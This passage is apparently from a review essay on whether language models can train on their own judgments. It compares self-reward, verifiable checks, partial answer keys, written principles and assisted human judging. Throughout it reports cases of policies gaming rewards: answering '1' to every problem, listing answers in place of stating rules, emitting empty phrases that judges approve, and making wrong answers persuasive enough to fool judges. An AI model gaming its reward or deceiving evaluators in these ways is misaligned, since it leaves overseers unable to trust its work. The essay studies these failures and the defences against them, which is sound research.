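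The third set, DAPO, is harder and has about 17,000 problems. Accuracy on it climbed for some 400 to 600 steps and reached about three-quarters of what training on correct answers eventually achieved. Accuracy then collapsed, just as the self-reward and the KL divergence from the original model jumped. By step 1,200 the model was answering every problem with incoherent text followed by the same final answer, 1.

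This is worse than what happened to question B, because here the model did generalise from one question to another. The model is rewarded when its attempts agree, and it can make all 32 agree either by solving the problem or by answering "1" to everything. Answering "1" always earns the full reward, even on problems the model can't solve. Generalisation could have preserved the right answer to question B, but here it spread the shortcut.

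The collapse happened again on DAPO with Qwen3-14B-Base, which is twice as large and had different pretraining, and the smaller model also declined on MATH after more than two passes through the data. In the CREAM experiments, Wang and colleagues had found that a different kind of self-reward lowered Llama-2's accuracy by nine points. A run on 30 test problems did not collapse, because the votes soon became unanimous and left the model no signal to learn from.

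Shafayat and colleagues tried several remedies on DAPO:

| Remedy | Result | What it needs from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Stop when accuracy peaks | Close to the best accuracy on every test | Correct answers to 1% of the problems, or about 170 |
| Take the votes once, from the original model, and never update them | Stable, with about the same accuracy as updated votes | Nothing |
| Train only on the easiest third of the problems | No collapse in three passes, and accuracy comparable to training on correct answers to the full set | Nothing, if "easy" means that the model's attempts mostly agree |

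Early stopping depends on an answer key, and known answers are a different source of reward. The other two remedies use no outside source of reward, but they offer little hope of open-ended improvement. On the easy problems, the self-reward quickly rose to about 0.9 and stayed there, leaving little to learn, and the researchers think the model could still collapse with longer training. Choosing problems on which the model already agrees with itself also steers it away from the hard ones, where self-reward is supposed to be most needed. Yang and colleagues also mention EVOL-RL, which adds a reward for answers that differ in meaning, to keep the model from settling on one response too soon.

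The result with fixed votes bears directly on the fourth premise. Yuan and colleagues thought self-reward had an advantage over a frozen reward model because the judge improves along with the policy. In this experiment the judge did not need to improve, since votes from the original model did as well as votes from the newest one and were safer. The gain therefore came from what the model knew before training. This is one kind of self-reward on one kind of task, and a judge that writes out its reasoning might benefit more from updating. But among the comparisons discussed here, I know of none in which an updated judge clearly beat a frozen copy of itself.

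### What happened when the judge was trained too

*Meta-Rewarding* trains the judge directly, so it is the natural place to look for a judge that improves. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* reports that the meta-judge, which is supposed to pick the more accurate of two judgments, chose the one that gave the higher score 63% of the time in the first round and 98% of the time in the second.

A meta-judge that always picked the higher score would reach the same verdicts without reading the answers, so by the second round the comparisons contained almost no information about accuracy. Each pair still taught the judge to prefer the more generous judgment, and its average score rose from 4.1 out of 5 to more than 4.7. When nearly every answer gets close to full marks, the scores do little to separate good answers from better ones. The judge partly made up for this by giving scores such as 4.75 and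 4.9, although its instructions asked for whole points.

At the same time, the meta-judge also became biased toward whichever judgment came first. When two judgments gave the same score, it chose the first one 48% of the time in round one and 88% in round two. The researchers had adjusted for position, but they say the bias persisted and held back further progress in the third round.

The model still wrote better answers, as judged by GPT-4, and it also became a better judge in some respects. On pairs of answers written by the original Llama model, its agreement with GPT-4 rose from 51% before self-training to 57% after four rounds. That is a real gain from a very low base, but the original Llama had already scored 56% before any of the training. This suggests that a model's writing can improve for several rounds while its judgment hardly improves, even though the premise requires better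 judgment.

A developer could respond by checking the judge against people on a small set of cases, but this can mislead. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026), a field report from September 2026, describes a language model that scored software on a five-point scale. An automatic process repeatedly ran this judge on cases with expert scores, studied the mismatches and rewrote the judge's instructions. With the resulting instructions, the judge's scores exactly matched the human scores 80% of the time on the 15 code directories used for tuning, but 51.9% of the time on all 54 directories.

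These percentages correspond to 12 of 15 and 28 of 54, so on the 39 directories outside the tuning set the judge matched only 16, or 41%. Overfitting probably doesn't explain the whole drop. Senior engineers scored only the 15, and a second model, tuned to agree with them, scored the other 39, so the standard changed along with the cases. Fifteen cases is also a very small sample. The result tests whether a judge that agrees with people on a few cases can be trusted on others, but it doesn't test self-training, because the process changed the judge's instructions and not its weights. On tasks that people can't assess, a developer could only trust a self-judge on the same basis, its agreement with people on a few other cases.

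Wahi also found that four attempts to tighten the rubric did no better than the original instructions, leaving exact agreement on the 54 directories between 42.6% and 46.3%. Having the judge give its reasons before its score, with the rubric unchanged, raised agreement from 42.6% to 51.9%. This is more consistent with the generation-verification gap than with the judge acquiring new standards, since the model could already judge somewhat better than it had been doing and the new procedure let it do so.

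### Competence and intent

So far "better judgment" has meant getting the facts right, but a judge also needs the right priorities. It might identify exactly what each program does and still rate the wrong one higher, because it gives more weight to tidy code than to preventing data loss.

Wahi gives an example of a judge that seems to have understood the facts but weighed them badly. A software library had production passwords written into it and silently discarded every error, yet the judge scored it 4 out of 5 and praised the error handling as defensive. In another case, a contract contained a stray semicolon and a 36-month term that broke the rules for such contracts. The system under evaluation flagged the term, but the judge failed it for not flagging the semicolon. More knowledge of contract law would not help a judge that treats a stray semicolon as more serious than a term that breaks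 the rules. These errors could also be called factual mistakes about consequences, and in practice the two kinds of error are often hard to tell apart.

Greater competence can even make a misplaced preference worse. Let a judge's score for an answer be

$$s = q + m + e$$

where $q$ is how well the answer does what people want, $m$ is how confident it sounds, and $e$ is random error. Suppose $q$ and $m$ are independent and normally distributed with variance 1, and the error is normal with variance 2. The judge then picks the answer that people would want in 67% of pairs. If it improves until the random error is gone, this rises to 75%.

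When one answer is better by 1 on what people want but sounds less confident by 2, the error-prone judge picks the better answer 31% of the time, and the improved judge never does. The improved judge agrees with people eight points more often overall, but it is reliably wrong when tone outweighs substance. The rise that Yuan and colleagues measured, from 78.7% to 81.7%, is compatible with this pattern, because overall agreement can increase even as the judge gets worse on such pairs.

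This gives a critic a strong case against self-reward as a method of *alignment*. What people want is a fact about people, so a model can learn it from what they write, choose and correct, but not by consulting itself. The self-reward loop would also run equally well on any preferences. Two models could have the same knowledge while one prefers candid answers and the other flattering ones. Each would score its favourite kind higher, train on the result and improve by its own standard, and nothing in either loop would bring their preferences closer to each other or to ours. In the superalignment regime, people can't catch the difference by reading the answers, because the argument for self-reward assumes that they can't judge them. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* concludes that improving models without human feedback is "a promising direction for achieving super alignment". The critic would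 say that it may be a route to superhuman ability but leaves the separate problem of alignment untouched.

The best reply is that people can supply their intent once, rather than with every verdict. They can state principles, give examples from tasks they understand, and leave the model to work out what those principles imply for harder tasks. The judges in the self-rewarding experiments began with a rubric that people wrote and examples that people had ranked. Pretraining adds an enormous record of what people value. On many tasks in the superalignment regime, people hardly disagree about values. Everybody wants a proof with no gaps and a program that doesn't delete the wrong files, but people lack the competence to tell whether they have them. Yang and colleagues similarly call human intent essential even in their most autonomous kind of training, and expect it to enter through objectives,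 initial data, constraints and independent audits.

A defender of self-judgment can add that an external reward model is no safer, because it learns what people approve of, which also differs from what they want. Wen and colleagues' evaluators approved wrong answers more often after the model was trained, and a reward model fitted to such approval would reward those answers too. If nobody can judge the answers, human labels also reveal little about what people want.

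I think the defender wins that comparison. Doubts about intent are no reason to go back to labels that people can't give reliably. The claim that people can supply intent *once* is much less secure, because the judge keeps changing in a self-reward loop. In the Meta-Rewarding experiment, the rubric stayed the same throughout, but two rounds of training on the model's own preferences changed how the judge applied it. The judge became more generous, which showed plainly in the average score. A change in which qualities the judge favored might not show up in any number the developer was watching.

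The obvious precaution is to use a frozen copy of the judge from before the loop began, whose standards people have had time to examine. The fixed votes in Shafayat and colleagues' experiment suggest that this may reduce accuracy only slightly. But a frozen judge is separate from the policy and doesn't update with it, so it is an external reward model, even if no person labelled its data. It would be as vulnerable to distribution shift as any other once the policy began to write answers unlike those the judge was built to assess.

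## Rewards that rest on neither human labels nor the model's opinion

Developers can score answers using mechanical checks, a small number of known answers, written principles, or human judges assisted by a model. The argument for self-reward leaves out these options because it is based on the assumption that the scorer must be either a model fitted to human labels or the policy itself. Only mechanical checks don't depend on anyone's opinion of an answer, but each of the other methods adds something that neither ordinary labels nor self-reward provides.

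### Verifiable rewards

A verifiable reward comes from a program that compares an answer with a key, runs code against tests, passes a proof to a proof checker, or reads a result from an environment, such as who won a game. The model attempts each problem several times, and training raises the probability of the attempts that pass. According to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 popularised this approach, and most open reasoning models now use it.

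Some of these checks, such as answer keys, work only on problems that somebody has already solved. A proof checker can also score new results. Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can verify, will accept a correct proof of a theorem that nobody has proved before. Many of the main results in OpenAI's October manuscripts came with proofs of this kind. On such tasks, the policy can still get a reliable reward after it surpasses every human judge, which is when, according to the argument, it must judge itself.

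Measured outcomes can also provide such rewards for some engineering and research. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one AI agent rewrites another's code. The second agent works on machine-learning and programming tasks and sees a public score while it works. The system then grades the agent's final solutions on hidden data and keeps a rewrite only if the average hidden score rises. In eight days, the system tried 99 rewrites and kept seven, which raised that score from 0.703 to 0.778. A research agent that people had developed over two years scored 0.749.

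The best of 99 noisy scores is usually partly luck, so the researchers also tested the final agent on four benchmarks that weren't used in the selection. It matched or beat the human-built agent on all four. On a separate set of tasks, the share of solutions that exploited flaws in the scoring fell from 55% to 32%, although nobody had selected for that. The experiment changed only the code around a model, not its weights, so it doesn't show that the same rewards would work in training. But it does show that a self-improving system can make progress without human labels or its own opinion of its work.

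In 2026, verifiable rewards cover mathematics with short answers, programming, logic puzzles, formal proofs, games, and some tasks on computer interfaces where a program can inspect the final state. Yang and colleagues point out that a policy doesn't get this kind of reward just by acting in an environment. Many web-search agents browse real pages, but their reward still comes from a reference answer or a language model's judgment. Creative writing and open-ended advice usually have neither a single right answer nor a result a program can check.

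The evidence also comes from a narrow range of models and tasks. Gupta and Joshi's survey includes 46 studies that train a policy. Of these, 44 use a Qwen model, and most of the tasks are mathematical.

### What an incomplete check misses

A check measures only part of what people want, and training can widen the gap between passing the check and doing what they want. HumanEval is a set of small programming problems. When researchers used 80 times as many tests to check models' solutions, pass rates fell by as much as 28.9%. For 28.5% of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, an automated attacker found a patch that passed the tests but was known to be wrong.

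*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example of a policy exploiting such a gap. A model sees several trains, some going east and some west, and has to state a rule such as "trains carrying red cars go east". The checker tests only whether the output assigns the right direction to each train, so some models passed by listing each train with its direction instead of stating a rule. GPT-5 and Olmo3, which had trained on verifiable rewards, did this, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 did not, though the two groups also differ in many other ways. A stricter check, which also tries the output on a logically equivalent version of the puzzle, nearly eliminated the difference between reward and real success.

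Proof checkers have a different weakness. Lean confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but somebody has to translate the original question into that statement. If the translation contains contradictory assumptions, anything follows from them, and the checker will accept a worthless proof. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five benchmarks that reported 4,833 defects, including empty statements of this sort. People can still check a translation much more easily than an ordinary proof, because they need to understand a statement of a few lines rather than an argument of a hundred pages.

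Most checks also ignore how the model reached its answer, but *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) turned written policies into programs that can check both a decision and the reasons for it. When it replaced the exact check of the reasons with a more lenient approximation, the model's true reward fell in every replication, significantly in most. This kind of check works only where somebody can write the rules as code.

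A check doesn't have to be perfect to be useful. Let $\rho^+$ be the chance that it passes a wrong answer and $\rho^-$ the chance that it rejects a right one. If errors depend only on whether the answer is right, the average reward for a right answer exceeds that for a wrong one by

$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

Training compares attempts with one another, so the strength of the learning signal depends on $J$, the share of right answers a checker accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, one rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, for a $J$ of about 0.90. A language model doing the same job rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, for a $J$ of 0.50. At $J = 0$ the reward carries no information about which answers are right, and below 0 wrong answers earn more reward on average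 than right ones.

A policy can tolerate many random errors in its rewards. When researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, which gives a $J$ of only 0.2, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500. It reached 75.9% with clean rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% of the rewards reversed.

Errors that the policy can learn to trigger are far more dangerous, even when they are rare at the start. In one experiment, the researchers built a checker that passed any answer containing the word "python", and the policy's accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. In another, a language model acting as judge tended to approve answers with a standard opening phrase, and training continued until 94% of the outputs were just the words "Thought Process:". Similarly, a reward model trained on unreliable human labels can average out scattered mistakes but not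 shared ones.

Developers can look for such flaws before training starts. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) recommends testing a checker with many unusual inputs, after finding that simple search and learning methods could turn realistic bugs into high rewards for wrong answers. Developers can also check a sample of the accepted answers more carefully during training and correct the reward accordingly. This reduced exploitation in the simplified decision problems of *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026). In *Gaia2* (2026), a test environment for AI agents, researchers found a flaw only after training had begun. Their agent learned to get false passes from the part of the check that used a language model, and they stopped it by adding another check.

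People can make these repairs when they can recognise a false pass. Otherwise, they have to find the flaw in the checker itself, which may be much simpler than the work it checks.

### A small share of known answers

Often a developer knows the right answer to some questions but not most. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, tested how far a few such answers can go. Their policy, Qwen3-4B-Base, solved school mathematics problems from GSM8K. An evaluator then read each solution and answered a general question, "Is the answer correct?" The reward was the logarithm of the probability that it gave to "yes". With several evaluators and several questions, the reward is a weighted sum:

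$$r(x,y) = \sum_j v_j \sum_k w_k \log p_{j,k}$$

Here $p_{j,k}$ is the probability that evaluator $j$ gives the desired answer to question $k$, and $v_j$ and $w_k$ are weights that the developer sets.

Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90% when the policy served as its own evaluator, almost exactly as it did in a parallel run that used the correct answers. Using a frozen copy of the starting model as the evaluator worked about as well, so here too the evaluator didn't need to improve along with the policy.

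When the researchers continued training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The policy had learned to write solutions that repeated the final answer or claimed that "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". Adding three frozen models from other developers to the panel of evaluators made the reward curve smoother but didn't prevent the collapse, because most of the panel approved the same empty phrases.

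Known answers did prevent it. On some prompts, the researchers showed the evaluator the correct answer before asking their question. Accuracy stayed stable when they did this on 10% of prompts, and declined only slightly when they did it on 1%.

Rentschler and Roberts think the known answers anchor the evaluator's idea of correctness. Using a logarithm for the reward may also help. Suppose the evaluator gives a persuasive wrong solution a 99% chance of "yes" and an honest right one 95%. The reward is the logarithm of that chance, so the wrong solution leads by only 0.04. If the evaluator is given the right answer and lowers the wrong solution to 0.1%, the honest solution leads by 6.9. Over 100 prompts, one with a known answer, persuasive wrong solutions gain about 4.1 and lose 6.9, so training discourages them. Rentschler and Roberts left out the standard GRPO step of dividing each group's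 rewards by their spread. That step would make every prompt count about equally, and the other 99 would then outweigh the one with a known answer.

One per cent is therefore unlikely to be enough everywhere. Gupta and Joshi report a study of self-generated rewards in which known answers for 20% of problems prevented collapse when the researchers chose the problems carefully, but not when they chose them at random. The experiments with trigger words needed a trusted check at every second training step to prevent collapse, and the policy still kept producing the trigger. A formal check can sometimes replace human-supplied answers. In one test, a model trained on majority votes that had to pass a Lean check averaged 35.40 across nine benchmarks, compared with 35.56 for a model trained on correct answers.

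The school mathematics experiment also had an advantage that wouldn't exist in the superalignment regime. The questions with known answers came from the same set as the rest, so the policy couldn't tell which questions a trick would fail on. If people know the answers only to easier questions, a policy could learn to answer those accurately while giving merely persuasive answers to the hard ones. Developers might reduce this risk by including hard questions whose answers come from a proof checker or from later events.

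The same paper also shows that a model's opinion can measure something an answer key leaves out. In another experiment, the prompt included the correct answer during training but a random one at test time. A policy rewarded for correct answers and a policy whose evaluator was asked only about correctness both learned to justify whatever answer the prompt contained. When the evaluator was asked whether the solution led logically from the question to an answer, the trained policy ignored the false answers and got over 80% of the problems right.

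### Written principles

Written principles can replace many human comparisons. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a language model applies them to produce the preference pairs that train a reward model. In *SALMON*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) note that earlier work of this kind mainly made models safer after they had already been trained on human preferences. They ask whether principles could replace those preferences entirely.

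In their method the reward model reads the principles too, each time it scores an answer:

1. The starting policy writes two answers to a prompt.
2. The same model compares them under each principle, in both orders to cancel out any preference for the first position. The difference between the log-probabilities of its two possible verdicts measures how strongly it prefers one answer.
3. The researchers draw a random set of principles and reverse some of them, so that "be concise" might become "avoid addressing the task directly".
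4. The principle with the strongest preference decides the label. If honesty favours answer A by 1.2 and concision favours B by 0.4, the label is A, but if the honesty principle has been reversed, the label is B.
5. The reward model learns to predict these labels from the prompt, the answers and the principles, so it has to follow the principles and can't simply learn one fixed idea of a good answer.

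During reinforcement learning, the reward model applies three randomly chosen principles to each prompt. People wrote 31 principles and six example answers for the whole project. The resulting assistant, Dromedary-2, scored 7.4 out of 10 on MT-Bench. LLaMA-2-Chat, which Meta built from the same pretrained model with 27,540 example answers and about 1.4 million human comparisons, scored 6.9. GPT-4 graded the answers, and training also included bonuses for length and for answering in several languages, so the principles may not account for all of the difference.

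*SALMON* is particularly relevant to the claim that a fixed reward model must go out of date. In early runs, the policy raised its score by giving vague advice instead of solutions, praising its own answers, and adding unnecessary lessons. Sun and colleagues wrote one new principle against each habit, and the same reward model then penalised those habits. Normally, a developer would collect new human comparisons and refit the reward model.

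But the researchers had to notice these habits before they could write principles against them. Self-praise is easy to see, but a gap that a policy had learned to hide in a long proof would be harder to notice. A principle against such gaps would help only if the reward model could find them. As in Constitutional AI, the principles add no evidence about which particular answers are good.

People can partly check how a model applies a principle to work they can't judge. They can take a proof that Lean has accepted, reverse an inequality in its informal version, and see whether the reward model's score falls. Nobody has to understand the whole proof to know that the altered version is worse. *Gaia2* tested its own check in a similar way, by making changes known to either preserve or break correct sequences of actions. Such tests can reveal that a reward model misses obvious damage, but they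 can't show that it would catch the subtler flaws that a policy finds during training.

A reward model can also correctly apply an inadequate principle. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that trained policies on rubrics for medical answers. With a weak judge, the share of newly credited criteria that the answers didn't meet grew from 39% to 65% during training. There was no such trend with a strong judge. Yet when language-model judges compared the answers without a rubric, they still preferred those of the untrained model on 78.4% of prompts. By these judges' standard, the policy had become worse at answering even as it got better at satisfying the rubric. Only a comparison of whole answers revealed this, and people couldn't reliably check such a comparison in the superalignment regime.

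### Human judges with a model's help

The argument's first premise is about people working alone. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, a post he wrote while at OpenAI, Jan Leike disputes how much that premise matters. He proposes recursive reward modelling, in which a developer trains a model on tasks that people can judge, then uses it to help people judge harder ones, for example by pointing out flaws. The developer trains a new reward model on these assisted judgments and uses it to train a better model, which can help with even harder tasks.

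*The Road to Artificial SuperIntelligence* (Kim, Yi and colleagues, 2024) describes a related method, debate, in which two AI systems argue for competing answers and a judge chooses between them. The hope is that a judge who couldn't find an error alone can recognise it once the opposing system points it out.

Leike is optimistic because he thinks evaluating work is usually easier than producing it. If a person with an assistant can judge work better than a similarly capable model can produce it, human judgment can keep up with the policy. The reward model would then have the same limits as assisted people, which may be much less severe than those of people working alone. He doesn't expect this to work forever, but it only has to work until AI systems take over much of the research on aligning their successors.

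As evidence, he points to an experiment at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Writing a paper takes over 1,000 hours and reviewing it about 12, yet two committees agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree about 63% of the time. Reviewers can also agree because they make the same mistake.

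Direct tests of AI assistance for human judges have had mixed results. A model's criticisms helped OpenAI's labellers find more of the planted flaws, but the people in Recchia and colleagues' study were still slightly less accurate than the model they consulted. A model that searches for flaws, or two models in a debate, might help more than one that only defends its answer.

The policy may also learn to exploit the assistant, which Kim and colleagues identify as a common weakness of methods that rely on one. Yang and colleagues describe a 2026 study in which a policy trained against a language-model judge learned to make wrong answers more convincing, and these answers also deceived judges from other model families. Several different assistants may therefore offer less protection than the same number of independent ones would. Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that nine leading models, used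 as judges, provided about as much information as two independent votes. More encouragingly, they also report that an AI auditor that didn't know which judge had supplied the rewards flagged all six training runs where the policy had exploited its judge.

The hardest cases are when a model gives a correct answer but can't show why it's correct. Suppose a model writes code that works only if a certain large number is prime. If the number isn't prime, a critic could prove it by finding a divisor, but that may be practically impossible for a number so large. People can still check the claim with a statistical test. In one common test, each round detects a non-prime at least three-quarters of the time, so a non-prime has less than a one-in-a-million chance of passing ten rounds. Leike answers that a good assistant could explain such a test and people could accept its result.

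If the model has a reliable intuition about the code but can't offer a test, Leike would throw the code away, even though it might be correct. He accepts that this could make AI systems less useful. A developer who relies on self-reward would keep the code if the model was confident in it. The clearest practical difference between the two approaches is that self-reward lets training use knowledge the model can't justify to anybody, while recursive reward modelling gives up that knowledge so that people can still check what they reward. Leike describes relying mainly on generalisation, without evaluating the results, as "flying blind".

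Some tasks provide no evidence to check, no matter how many resources are available. Leike discusses a model that can design a drug by predicting its effects on the body but can't explain them. Human trials would reveal quick side effects but miss very slow ones. Even with assistance, people would be no better able to judge the drug than the model was to design it. The only remaining reward would be based on the drug's eventual outcome, which would arrive too late.

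### How much people still supply

Yang and colleagues arrange training methods on a five-level ladder, according to what people have to keep providing while the model learns.

| Level | What people supply during training | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | An answer, test or preference for every task | Human preference labels, answer keys |
| L1 | Criteria, built into an evaluator that can be used repeatedly | Ordinary reward models, Constitutional AI, *SALMON* |
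| L2 | Tasks and environments, but few or no judgments | Majority votes, confidence rewards, proof checkers, game results |
| L3 | Broad goals, constraints and starting conditions | Systems that also generate their own tasks |
| L4 | Intent, safety limits and independent oversight | An idealised loop in which rewards, tasks and policy develop together |

A verdict from a person helped by an AI assistant belongs at L0, because a person still has to judge each answer. Rentschler and Roberts's method combines levels by using known answers for a few prompts and a model's judgment for the rest.

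The ladder shows where human labour goes, but a higher level doesn't mean a more trustworthy reward. L2 includes both majority votes, which consist entirely of the policy's own beliefs, and Lean proofs, which are independent of them. Yang and colleagues say that the ladder doesn't measure reliability, and that a reward's cost, independence and validity are separate properties. The argument that human labels are slow and expensive is mostly about cost, while the stronger argument for self-reward, about superhuman models, depends on independence and validity.

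### What developers use

In published accounts summarised by Yang and colleagues, developers chose the reward to fit the task. DeepSeek-R1 used answer matching and program tests, and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 was trained on whether Lean accepted its proofs. Lean can't check proofs in ordinary language, so for these DeepSeekMath-V2 used a language model that checks whether a proof is correct, complete and rigorous, and rewarded the policy for fixing the flaws it identified. ByteDance's Seed1.5-Thinking combined verifiers for checkable tasks with a learned reward model for open-ended ones. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 used written criteria for success and tool use.

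These models date from 2025, and their developers publish more about training than many competitors do, so other developers may train differently. Anthropic was still using human labels for a production reward model when Wen and colleagues ran their Claude 4 experiments that year. None of these accounts describes a model whose only reward is its own judgment. Developers use mechanical checks where they can and still use learned evaluators, including external reward models, for the remaining tasks.
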